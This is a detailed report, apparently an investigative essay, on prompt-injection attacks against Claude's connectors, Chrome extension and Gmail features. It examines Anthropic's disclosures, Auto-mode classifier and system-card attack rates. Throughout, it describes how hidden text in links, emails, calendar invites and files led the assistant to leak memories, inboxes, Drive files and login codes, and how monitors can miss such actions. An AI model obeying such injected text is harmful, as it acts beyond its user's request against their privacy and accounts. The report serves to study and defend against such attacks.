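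In *Claudy Day*, Luz (2026) again found the upload route open in March. The attacker hid instructions in a link that opened Claude with a question already filled in, and the user only had to press Enter. In an ordinary chat, the attack could reveal past conversations, and Luz warned that connectors would greatly increase what an attacker could reach. Anthropic fixed the flaw that allowed hidden instructions before publication and was still working on the others, including the upload route. Oasis Security, where Luz works, later used a similar link in Claude Desktop to run code through Anthropic's official extension for local files.

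Anthropic had also strictly limited Claude's tool for opening web pages. According to *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026), the tool was meant to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a web search had returned, so an attacker could not simply tell Claude to add private details to an address and visit it.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links in pages it had already opened, and he used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past chats. Anthropic told him it already knew about the problem and paid no bounty. It then stopped the tool from following such links.

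### Mail read in the browser

Anthropic received two reports about Claude's Chrome extension a day apart and responded to them very differently. On 26 December 2025, Koi reported that any website could send commands to the extension. Anthropic confirmed the flaw the next day and released a fix on 15 January 2026.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, published on 27 December, describes an attack in which a user asks Claude to summarise recent email and hidden instructions in one message make it run code in the browser. Zenity used this to copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive. It also intercepted login codes to take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. With the Claude.ai account, the attacker could then use any service the victim had connected to Claude through hosted connectors.

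Zenity says the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting, because running code did not require the usual approval. Claude still had to ask the user to approve a plan that included access to Drive, but the plan looked reasonable.

Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and on 27 January ruled a second one ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity did not say why Anthropic made either decision, but said the risks persisted. Cyber Security News' *Claude in Chrome Prompt Injection Steals Gmail Codes* (2026) covered the work on 28 August, around the time Anthropic published near-zero attack success rates for newer models. Zenity's work does not contradict those rates, because Zenity did not name the model it attacked or give a success rate.

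A flaw that LayerX called ClaudeBleed let a second, malicious browser extension give Claude arbitrary instructions, including instructions for Gmail and Drive. Anthropic responded in May 2026 by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. The security firm Manifold reported on 21 May that other extensions could still start those tasks, some of which read the user's mail and calendar.

The flaw was still present eight versions later, in July. IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) said that Claude could act without the user's approval, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that users in the default mode still had to click an approval box. The danger was therefore greatest for people who had turned approvals off.

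### What Anthropic placed outside its threat model

Anthropic told LayerX that the calendar attack "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks it undertakes to defend against. Its spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) that the attack requires a user to have chosen to install both tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommended the same caution with MCP servers as with other third-party software. In an email quoted in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, it argued that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices".

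Anthropic's reply is a fair answer to LayerX's claim that the attack needs no confirmation. The user may have given that confirmation weeks earlier by letting Desktop Commander run unsupervised. Letting a program execute any command is a serious risk regardless of what the calendar contains.

The advice about third-party software is less convincing, because neither tool was malicious and the attacker was the sender of an invitation. Configuration can serve as a security boundary only if users know which combinations of tools are dangerous, and Anthropic did not tell them this in its December 2025 article on Gmail and Calendar.

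Outside experts disagreed about who was responsible. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, told CSO Online that chaining actions is what agents are for, and that companies should control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released desktop extensions without one. Lambros has the better argument on this point, because a sandbox would limit the damage even though it would not stop Claude from treating a calendar entry as instructions.

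Anthropic was generally quick to fix ordinary programming faults, such as those Koi reported, and more reluctant when the attack depended on Claude obeying text it had read. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic also told Rehberger that a later attack on Claude Code reflected behaviour "working as designed". There were exceptions: Anthropic eventually accepted Rehberger's October report and closed the gap Paul had found. In both cases, it could block the route by which data could leave without making Claude immune to instructions in the text it reads.

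Anthropic's reply to LayerX does not establish how the company would treat an attack on the hosted Google connectors. Anthropic builds and runs these connectors itself, so it could not describe them as local tools that the user had chosen to install.

### Whether the published advice would have helped

Anthropic's guidance was often least specific where users most needed to know about other people's text:

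| Attack | What Anthropic had warned about | Whether the advice would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Support ticket read through Atlassian's server, June 2025 | Malicious servers, but not hostile text from a genuine one | Yes, if the engineer had switched off the tool that writes to tickets |
| Email or calendar event that ran code on the computer, July 2025 and February 2026 | Nothing about injection in the Gmail and Calendar article | Yes, but the advice to switch off irrelevant tools was in the article on custom servers |
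| Document that leaked a past chat, October 2025 | This danger, including leaks of data from Google connections | Rarely, because the upload could finish before the user stopped it |
| Email read in Chrome, December 2025 | Hostile emails, with a detailed example | Little, because Gmail looks like a trusted site and the attack could work with approvals on |
| Word file opened in Cowork, January 2026 | Prompt injection and suspicious actions | Yes, if the user had kept sensitive files away from Claude |

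The most effective advice was to restrict what Claude could access before it read anything. PromptArmor pointed out that Anthropic told Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from Claude but also encouraged them to let it organise their desktops.

Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reported in September 2026 that Claude warns Gmail users about prompt injection when they first allow it to send email.

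## August to December 2026: sending email and acting without approval

Before August 2026, a hostile email could mislead Claude through the Gmail connector but could not make Claude email anyone. That month, Anthropic let Claude send email from the user's account, with an approval prompt as the main safeguard. About ten weeks later, Anthropic announced that Auto mode, which can run actions without that prompt, would become the default for new sessions.

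### From drafts to sent mail

The Google connectors had been moving in this direction for months. On 7 December 2025, *Claude for Gmail* (2025), Anthropic's web page for the server behind the connector, already offered to help users "compose drafts". Nine days later, Anthropic's support article still told users that Claude could not create or change emails or calendar events. The server may have had tools that the Claude apps did not yet use.

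Claude could send emails in Gmail by 18 August 2026. Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* quoted Anthropic's announcement: "You control when it needs your approval." Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026), published the next day, cited a post by Anthropic on X. By then Claude could also share, move and trash files in Google Drive, and create, update and delete calendar events.

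Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) don't confirm the date. On 4 September, the only August entries concerned plugin scanning and memory, and by 25 November Anthropic still hadn't added one about Gmail. However, Anthropic had announced in a release note of 7 July that Claude could send mail through the Microsoft 365 connector. It explained that administrators had to consent to the new permissions and turn the tools on before any employee could use them.

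Email is the most obvious new route for stolen data, but sharing a Drive file with an outsider works just as well and doesn't require a message. Stolen text can also go in a calendar event's description, which attendees can read. Engadget reports that Claude can trash or archive a message but not permanently delete it, which limits an attacker's ability to destroy mail.

### The support article in November 2026

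In the 27 November copy of its article on the Google connectors, Anthropic told users that Claude asks for approval by default before sending email or sharing, moving or trashing Drive files. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members can let Claude take these actions without asking each time.

A month earlier, Anthropic had made the same promise without mentioning Auto mode. By late November, it had added "outside Auto mode" throughout. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces the prompt, and Anthropic warned, "The check can miss risky actions." Users who want to approve actions themselves can choose Manual mode or, where available, set a tool to "Always ask".

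Anthropic was more candid in that sentence than anywhere in the 2025 versions, where it did not admit that any protection might fail. But it did not explain what makes an action risky or why Claude might attempt one. It also did not mention prompt injection, so most readers will probably think of Claude's own mistakes.

On 22 October Anthropic added a note to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its August post about its programming tool. According to the note, Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. If that happened on schedule, many subscribers who opened a new session in November were already in Auto mode, which Anthropic had excluded from its promise. The phrase "By default, outside Auto mode" is accurate, but readers who don't know that Auto mode is itself the default will conclude that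 Claude asks first.

The Help Center could add to the confusion because Anthropic also uses the name "Auto" for a setting unrelated to approval. In *Manage Claude's tool access* (2026), "Auto" refers to how Claude decides which connectors to load into a chat.

Anthropic also widened what Claude can read. In October Claude could see only a Gmail attachment's metadata. By 27 November it could open attachments of up to about 12 MB, though in an ordinary chat the code sandbox had to be on. A stranger could now put hostile text in an attached document as well as in the email. The January attack on Cowork had begun with a Word file. Claude could also read comments in Google Docs, which it could not do in early 2025, so someone who could comment on a document but not edit it could put text where Claude could read it. Anthropic presented both changes as features and gave no advice about files or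 comments from strangers.

### How an approval prompt stops an injected instruction

Suppose an accountant asks Claude to summarise the week's emails from suppliers. One contains hidden text telling Claude to forward the latest payroll message to an outside address. If Claude follows it in Manual mode, the attack runs into the prompt:

1. Claude requests the forwarding tool and fills in the message and the recipient.
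2. The app holds the request and asks the accountant to approve it.
3. The accountant, who wanted only a summary, refuses, and the payroll message stays in the mailbox.

She can stop this without knowing about prompt injection, because the task she gave Claude didn't involve forwarding email. The approval prompt protects her much less if she asked Claude to answer the suppliers, because she then expects it to send mail and has to judge the contents of each reply. A hostile supplier could ask for its competitors' prices, and Claude could include them in a polite reply with the right name, the right subject and an address she knows. She might not read the one paragraph that contains the prices.

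Users can also turn off the approval prompt. In September, Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explained that each Gmail tool can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Block". By default, tools that only read mail are set to "Always allow", and tools that write or delete are set to "Needs approval". Engadget suggested loosening the settings once users are comfortable with the quality and tone of Claude's replies. This advice, like Anthropic's 2025 test for "Allow always", does not account for what strangers might send.

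Even when Claude is set to ask for approval, users can approve requests out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and that people stop paying close attention after seeing many of them. By August the approval rate was 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

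Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful.

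People may be better at reviewing emails. Anthropic found that the same programming users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. An email is written in plain language, so it is arguably more like a plan than a line of code, and the accountant would see far fewer prompts in a day than a programmer. Anthropic did not report how often people catch a bad email.

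### What the automated check looks for

Anthropic developed Auto mode for programmers. The first announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explained that a classifier reviews each tool call before it runs, looking for actions such as mass deletion, theft of sensitive data and malicious code. Anthropic's engineering account says that tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, skip this review.

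By August, Anthropic described the classifier as targeting actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. As in Chrome, another program scans what Claude reads and adds a warning to the context window if it finds a likely injection. An injected instruction therefore has to get past the scan, Claude's own resistance and the classifier.

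Anthropic's evidence for the check is fairly strong in the setting where it was tested. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so neither would have stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten of all the dangerous commands.

The results on prompt injection look even better, but they are weaker evidence about the check. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto mode. But even with approvals and additional safeguards off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the check had almost nothing to stop. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The attacks had also been optimised against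 an older model, Opus 4.7.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, created a harder test by inserting synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautioned against treating this as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weak points.

Anthropic made clear in its October note that all these figures are for Claude Code. It said it had used the findings to strengthen Auto mode across its products, but it gave no results for email, where the check is harder. Before Claude uploads code, the classifier can look up whether the destination is public or private, but an email address has no such label. Almost every useful email goes to someone else, so leaving the mailbox isn't enough to make a message suspicious. The classifier has to determine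 whether this recipient should receive this information, which is the judgement the accountant might get wrong.

Auto mode also changes what the older settings do. According to *2.2 Modes and Governance*, a third-party training course on Claude, Claude asks the user before using a tool set to "Needs approval" in Manual mode, but in Auto mode the automated check decides instead. If so, someone who kept Engadget's recommended setting in September could have stopped getting prompts in November without changing the Gmail connector's settings. The course also says that writing tools set to "Always allow" go through the check, so Auto mode gives some protection to people who had none. Tools set to "Block" remain blocked, so that setting is safest for anyone who never wants Claude to send mail.

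### The Gmail page that still called the connector read-only

Anthropic's two descriptions of the Gmail connector were incompatible at the start of December:

| | Support article, 27 November | Gmail connector page, 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | All users | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans |
| Writing drafts | Yes | No |
| Sending, replying and forwarding | Yes, with approval by default outside Auto mode | No |
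| Organising mail with labels | Yes | No, Claude can't modify messages |
| Opening attachments | Yes, up to about 12 MB | Not mentioned |
| Approval prompts and Auto mode | Explained | Not mentioned |

The support article is almost certainly right. Anthropic announced email sending in August, Engadget described the settings that control it, and Powerdrill (2026), an AI software vendor, quoted a directory page on which Anthropic also said Claude could send email. The conflicting page lists the Ultra plan, which first appears in the 2026 release notes on 5 November, so someone apparently edited the page after August but left the read-only description in place.

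This mistake is dangerous because it understates what Claude can do. A reader who believes that Claude can't send mail has no reason to look for an approval setting, and will expect a hostile email to produce a bad summary at worst. An administrator who relied on the page could enable Gmail for a whole company without realising that Claude could then email its customers.

### What the press warned about

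Reporters disagreed about how much control users had. Schoon's headline emphasised that Claude could send email without approval, while Hindustan Times' *Claude can now read and reply to your Gmail messages* said that a human must approve every email. Schoon was closer to the truth, since users could turn off the default approval step. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported that users were divided over the feature.

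Most of the concern was about mistakes and privacy. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* warned that Claude might invent something and send it unreviewed, and that a rogue browser extension could make it send mail secretly. BGR's *Claude Can Now Send And Reply To Your Gmail* raised the concern that emails could be used for training. Anthropic rules this out for connector data, but not always for details Claude repeats in a chat. Neither article discussed instructions hidden in incoming mail.

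In an article of 6 September, Engadget warned that an attacker could use hidden text in an email to make Claude collect verification codes for the victim's other accounts. It advised readers to keep approvals on, be careful with unfamiliar senders and use multi-factor authentication on their other accounts. Multi-factor authentication helps only if the second code doesn't arrive in the mailbox Claude can read.

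*Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* is the entry on the launch in the public AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor classed the feature as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly cause harm, and noted no actual incidents. The entry was machine-generated from news coverage, and the OECD states that the entry does not represent its official views. It adds little evidence of its own and describes the risk of inappropriate emails, but not the risk from attackers.

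Engadget, Tom's Guide and BGR quoted no reply from Anthropic to any of these concerns. Schoon quoted only the announcement and the support article.

### Whether the disclosures kept up with the powers

Anthropic added controls when it let Claude send email and act without approval. Sending required approval by default, owners could keep that requirement in place, and users could block the tool completely. Unlike a Help Center warning, these controls protect even people who have never read about prompt injection. Anthropic also acknowledged that its automated check can miss risky actions, which gives users a reason not to rely on it.

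There is also a reasonable case for Auto mode, because an automated check isn't subject to fatigue and may stop more attacks than people would if they approve nearly everything. Anthropic could have combined the two, for example by letting the check handle routine actions but requiring the user's approval before Claude emails a new address outside the organisation. Owners and careful users can get something similar by requiring approval for sending, but they need to know why they should.

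Anthropic told users that Claude could now send email, and eventually that a check might fail, but not that a stranger's email could cause Claude to act. It did give that warning to users of the Chrome extension, in a safety article where it called prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser. After August, Claude could do more than read Gmail, so read-only access could not justify leaving the warning out of the Gmail article.

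The best evidence that Anthropic did warn users is Engadget's report that Claude itself warns them about injection when they first allow it to send mail. A warning at that moment would reach far more people than a support article. But Engadget did not quote the warning and described it before Auto mode became the default, so it is unclear whether someone whose first email goes out without a prompt would ever see it. A user who misses the warning can learn from the support article how to switch to Manual, but not that having Claude read a week of mail from strangers is a good reason to do so.

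## What the system cards measured, and how the connector documents compare

Once Claude could send email, the damage a hostile message could do depended heavily on how often Claude would obey it. Anthropic published figures on this in its system cards. The test most like using a connector is in the autumn 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude handled simulated mail, Slack messages and shared documents through MCP, and about 8% of the attacks succeeded, or 6% with an extra safeguard. Most of Anthropic's other tests used a computer screen, a browser or a programming task, so they are better evidence about the model than about connectors.

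### The results, card by card

Anthropic's earlier cards gave a prevention score, the share of attacks that failed. The table converts these scores into attack success rates. A fixed attacker uses a prepared set of attacks. For adaptive attackers, Anthropic also reported how often at least one of many attempts worked.

| Model and date of card | Setting | Attacker | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
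|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Computer use, 176 tasks | Fixed | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Computer use, about 600 scenarios | Fixed | 29% | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.5, autumn 2025 | Mail, Slack and documents through MCP | Fixed | 8% | 6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | Fixed | 22% | 17.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Command-line tools, 500 cases | Fixed | 4% | 0.6% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Coding | Adaptive | 0.3% in one attempt, 10% within 200 | Not in this card |
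| Opus 4.5 | Computer use | Adaptive | 0% in one attempt, 0% within 200 | 0%, 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | Adaptive | 0% in one attempt, 0% within 200 | 0%, 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Stronger adaptive | 17.8% in one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | 9.7%, 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser, 389 scenarios | Adaptive, 10 attempts each | 0.49% of attempts, 2.83% of scenarios | 0.08%, 0.77% |
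| Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding, 40 scenarios | Trained on earlier models, 200 attempts each | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Computer use, 14 scenarios | Adaptive, 200 attempts each | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25%, 1 scenario |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Professional testers' attacks, 10 attempts each | 3.7% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0%, 0 scenarios |

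From Opus 4.5 onward, the figures are for extended thinking, a setting in which Claude reasons at length before it acts. The exception is the Opus 4.6 browser row, where Anthropic tested the safeguards only with that setting off. Anthropic has since published a card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so the last rows do not describe the newest models that people could connect to Gmail in November 2026.

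### Email on a screen, February to August 2025

Anthropic tested attacks in email tasks before it connected Claude to Gmail. For the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, it built 176 computer-use tasks in settings such as coding, web browsing and email. In one successful attack, a user asked Claude what a website recommended. The page directed Claude to the user's private cookies, the data that keeps people signed in to websites, and Claude copied them into the attacker's page.

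Anthropic trained the model to avoid such attacks and added classifiers that could stop Claude partway through a task. Together these cut the attacks' success rate from 26% to 12%, with false alarms in 0.5% of cases. Anthropic said it had made the attacks very challenging and that many did not yet exist outside its tests, so the 12% rate does not predict how often attacks would succeed in ordinary email. But Anthropic knew two months before the Gmail launch that its defences could fail in such tests.

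For the Claude 4 card, Anthropic expanded the test to about 600 scenarios, again including email. With safeguards, 11% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4 and 14% against Sonnet 4. Willison thought letting one attack in ten succeed was still a really bad result. He also noticed that the older 3.7 Sonnet resisted more attacks than Opus 4 when neither had safeguards.

That comparison may be weaker than it looks. Anthropic listed the same two scores for 3.7 Sonnet as in February, although the test had more than tripled in size. Anthropic may have rerun the model on the larger test and got the same results, or it may have copied the old scores into the new table.

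Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, published that August, still covered prompt injection under computer use. By then, people had been connecting Claude to Gmail for four months and to remote servers for three.

### The test closest to a connector

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the first of these cards to include a separate MCP test. Claude did routine work, such as reading and writing emails, through simulated servers for mail, Slack and shared documents. Some of the content contained instructions to do something else, and Anthropic counted an attack as successful if Claude followed them instead of doing its task. The older Sonnet 4 did almost as well as Sonnet 4.5, with 8.9% of attacks succeeding without the safeguard and 7.1% with it.

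In this test, hostile text reached Claude in the result of a tool call, as it does through a connector. The main difference is that Claude could write emails in the test, which it could not do through the Gmail connector until August 2026. Anthropic did not say whether anyone had to approve Claude's actions in the test. If nobody had to, the test overstates the danger for a user who reads approval prompts carefully.

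The safeguard, a classifier, stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that had got past Sonnet 4.5, compared with 85% in the test with command-line tools. Anthropic did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that mail is full of legitimate requests, so a hostile one stands out less than it would in a data file. The difference could also be partly chance, because the MCP test had at most 110 cases, so two percentage points is about two cases.

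The card's computer-use test included another email attack. A user asks Claude to summarise unread emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the latest payroll to an outside address.

Anthropic said it would expand its tests with more realistic attacks, but the prompt-injection sections of the cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 contain no further results for simulated mail through MCP. Anthropic reported much better results for newer models in other settings without showing how much had changed in this one, which mattered most to Gmail users.

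### Attackers that learn, November 2025 to July 2026

In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic warned that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist those attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It switched to Shade for its coding and computer use tests. Shade is an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its own attempts and from human testers.

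In computer use with extended thinking, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. Anthropic said that it was reporting progress and not claiming to have solved the problem, and that it would develop stronger attacks.

About ten weeks later, in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported testing Opus 4.5 again with a stronger version of Shade, using the same thinking setting and no safeguards. This time, at least one attempt succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. The model had not changed, so the zero in November had reflected the attacker's limits as much as the strength of the defence. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that made its earlier one look much less reassuring.

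The stronger test was deliberately severe. Every scenario was simple and contained an attack, and the attacker had trained against Claude. Anthropic reasonably expected attacks to succeed less often in real use, but it did not estimate how much less often.

Opus 4.6's resistance to attack varied widely by setting. VentureBeat pointed out that no attack succeeded against it in coding, while in computer use the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

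In the Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026, Anthropic reported low attack success rates in both settings. It also ran browser tests of Auto mode, including the probes that scan what Claude reads, using the software that runs Cowork. In Auto mode, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in only one of 129 scenarios.

Users of some models depended heavily on safeguards outside the model. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, the model released with Fable 5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 9 June. With Auto mode on, none did. For Opus 4.8, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 28 May, the success rate was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.08% with them.

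Gray Swan also produced benchmarks that allow comparisons with other companies' models. Claude did so well on an older one, Agent Red Teaming, that Anthropic retired it. The replacement, introduced in the Sonnet 5 card of June 2026, contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models. According to the Opus 5 card, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time. The 15-attempt rate for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, was 16.5%. The scenarios include theft of private data, but Anthropic did not say whether any involved a mailbox.

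### Why the rates do not form a series

The table's 12% figure from February 2025 and its zero from July 2026 can't be compared directly to show how much the risk fell. The first comes from a set of computer-use tasks and the second from a later browser test, and the two used different attacks and safeguards. The models almost certainly did improve, since newer ones usually beat older ones within the same card.

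The units also changed. The earlier cards count failed attacks across a set of tasks. Later ones may count successful attempts or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. This choice can change a result about tenfold. With updated safeguards, 0.08% of browser attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 0.77% of the scenarios.

Anthropic's December 2026 safety article for Chrome users also gives the 0.08% figure, saying that the attack success rate is below it. The article does not say whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios. In the system cards for Opus 4.6 and for Opus 4.8 in Auto mode, 0.08% is the share of attempts that succeeded. The share of scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts, which is the number a Chrome user worried about a persistent attacker would need, was almost ten times as high in both cases.

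Anthropic also changed the tests. For Opus 4.6, it corrected grading errors in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, so those scores differ from the ones it published earlier. Its browser test had 389 scenarios in February 2026 and 129 in July, with different attacks. In the earlier browser test for Opus 4.5, another Claude model judged whether attacks succeeded, and Anthropic said that model could mistake a failed attack for a successful one. The later tests used a program to check the result.

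Some of the tests are very small. The computer-use test for Opus 5 had 14 scenarios, so each accounts for about seven percentage points. The Opus 4.6 results are also consistent with 14 scenarios, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is eight. In the Opus 4.5 card, the older Sonnet 4.5 apparently did worse with safeguards than without them, with attacks succeeding within 200 attempts in 92.9% of scenarios compared with 85.7%. The difference is only one scenario, so the safeguards probably did not help the attacker.

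Comparisons between companies need care, even within one card. On the newer Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic ran Claude without additional safeguards but tested competitors through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Any such safeguards would favour the competitors. On the other hand, Anthropic noted that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable because that model had been a target in the contest that supplied the attacks.

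### What a 1% rate means over 100 attempts

If each hostile email has a 1% chance of making Claude obey it, independently of the others, the chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. Similar emails tend to fail together, and some situations are much easier to attack than others. If one scenario in ten has a 10% success rate and the rest are completely safe, the average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each, an attacker will have broken only about 10% of the scenarios.

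The successful attacks in Anthropic's tests were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. In computer use, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. In coding, attacks succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, the average success rate of 0.56% would have led to successes in about 27.

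Results from outside Anthropic's own tests show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time, and that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be over 99%. The Decoder did not specify whether the benchmark included attacks typed directly by the user. Anthropic reported those attacks both separately and as part of a combined score.

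Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker can practise on their own Claude account and send only the version that works, as the researcher from Pynt did in July 2025 by testing each draft in a new chat. The victim then receives one email with a much higher chance of success than 1%. But defenders can learn too, and Anthropic noted that repeated real-world attempts raise the chance of detection.

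The calculation is simpler for attackers who don't care who their victims are. If Claude reads the same email for 100,000 people and obeys it 1% of the time on average, the expected number of victims is 1,000. Dependence between the attempts would change only how far the actual number might be from 1,000. Anthropic noted in its system cards that one piece of hostile text in a shared document or public page can affect any agent that processes it, without the attacker choosing a target.

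The calculation also assumes that Claude reads the message. For its later browser test, Anthropic chose scenarios in which Claude always saw the attack. In a mailbox, Claude sees a hostile email only if it retrieves the email to answer a user's question, and most spam will never match a question.

### Whether the tested safeguards run in the connectors

In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic said it deployed its classifiers "across MCP, computer use, and tool use". Connectors to remote servers use MCP, so the classifiers may well have covered them. If they did, 6% was the best published estimate of how often a hostile email would get past Claude and its safeguards in autumn 2025. But Anthropic did not name its connectors or the Claude apps, and programmers also use MCP in their own products.

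Later statements were less specific. Anthropic said the safeguards for Opus 4.6 were on by default in "many" of its agentic products. In the Opus 5 card, it said probes ran across "many" products and Auto mode was available in some, but specified that the probes always run in Cowork and that all products using Claude in Chrome offer Auto mode. The Gmail connector does not appear in either statement.

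By November 2026, Auto mode was probably the default for most paying subscribers, so Gmail users may have had both layers of protection. But Anthropic measured the zero rates on attacks in web pages, so they cannot be assumed to apply to Gmail. On a web page, a classifier might detect Claude opening a strange site or submitting a form, whereas in Gmail it has to detect wrong information in an ordinary reply.

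Safeguards can also differ between products that use the same model. In its September 2025 documentation on computer use, Anthropic told developers they could ask it to turn off the extra layer of protection, which might not suit products that run without a person watching. Anthropic also adjusts safeguards after release. The updated browser safeguards described in the Opus 4.6 card let through slightly more attacks than the previous version, in three scenarios instead of one, but raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic. This may have been sensible, since people tend to turn off protection that constantly interrupts them. An attack success rate therefore applies to a specific version of the safeguards as well as a specific model.

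### The connector documents beside the cards

The table compares the system cards with connector documents from around the same dates, using the four questions from the opening section. The connector documents are the copies described earlier, so their wording may differ from what was online on the day a card came out.

| Card | Connector document | Threat named | What it asks of the user | Protection claimed | Rate given |
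|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Launch announcement for the Google connectors, 15 April 2025 | None | Check citations | Secure search and "enterprise-grade security" | None |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Article on custom integrations, 2 May 2025 | Malicious servers | Choose trusted servers, review requests, disable write tools in Research, isolate sensitive data | Protections that attempt to block attacks | None |
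| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, autumn 2025 | Gmail and Calendar article, 16 December 2025 | None | Nothing about hostile text | Limits on access and storage | None |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Article on custom connectors, 20 January 2026 | Malicious servers | Much the same as in May 2025, without isolating sensitive data | Protections that attempt to block attacks | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026, and Opus 5, July 2026 | Page on connector verification, 27 June 2026 | Prompt injection, without saying who might attempt it | Trust the developer and check permissions | Built-in protections | None in the warning |
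| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Article on the Google connectors, 27 November 2026 | None | Approve actions, or choose Manual mode | Approval prompts outside Auto mode, and a check that can miss risky actions | None |

The largest gap is in the third row. In the November 2025 card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic defined prompt injection with the example of a malicious instruction in an email that Claude summarises. The card warned that the attack is particularly dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. A few weeks later, Anthropic's article for people about to let Claude summarise their email still did not mention the attack.

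The timing in July 2026 is also awkward. The Opus 5 system card accurately described the danger, giving the example of an email with hidden text telling Claude to send out all recent internal communications. Less than a month later, Claude could send mail through the Gmail connector, which made that attack possible there.

In both the cards and the articles, Anthropic acknowledged at times that its protections could fail. The May 2025 article on custom servers did so with the word "attempt" but gave no failure rate. The Claude 4 card, from the same month, reported that about one attack in nine got past Opus 4 and its safeguards in computer use.

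### Whether a test of the model covers every product

Anthropic could argue that it did not need to test each connector. The same model runs in all its products, so training that makes Claude better at ignoring instructions in a web page should also help with instructions in an email. Opus 5 was harder to attack than Opus 4.8 in every setting Anthropic tested, which suggests much of the improvement was general.

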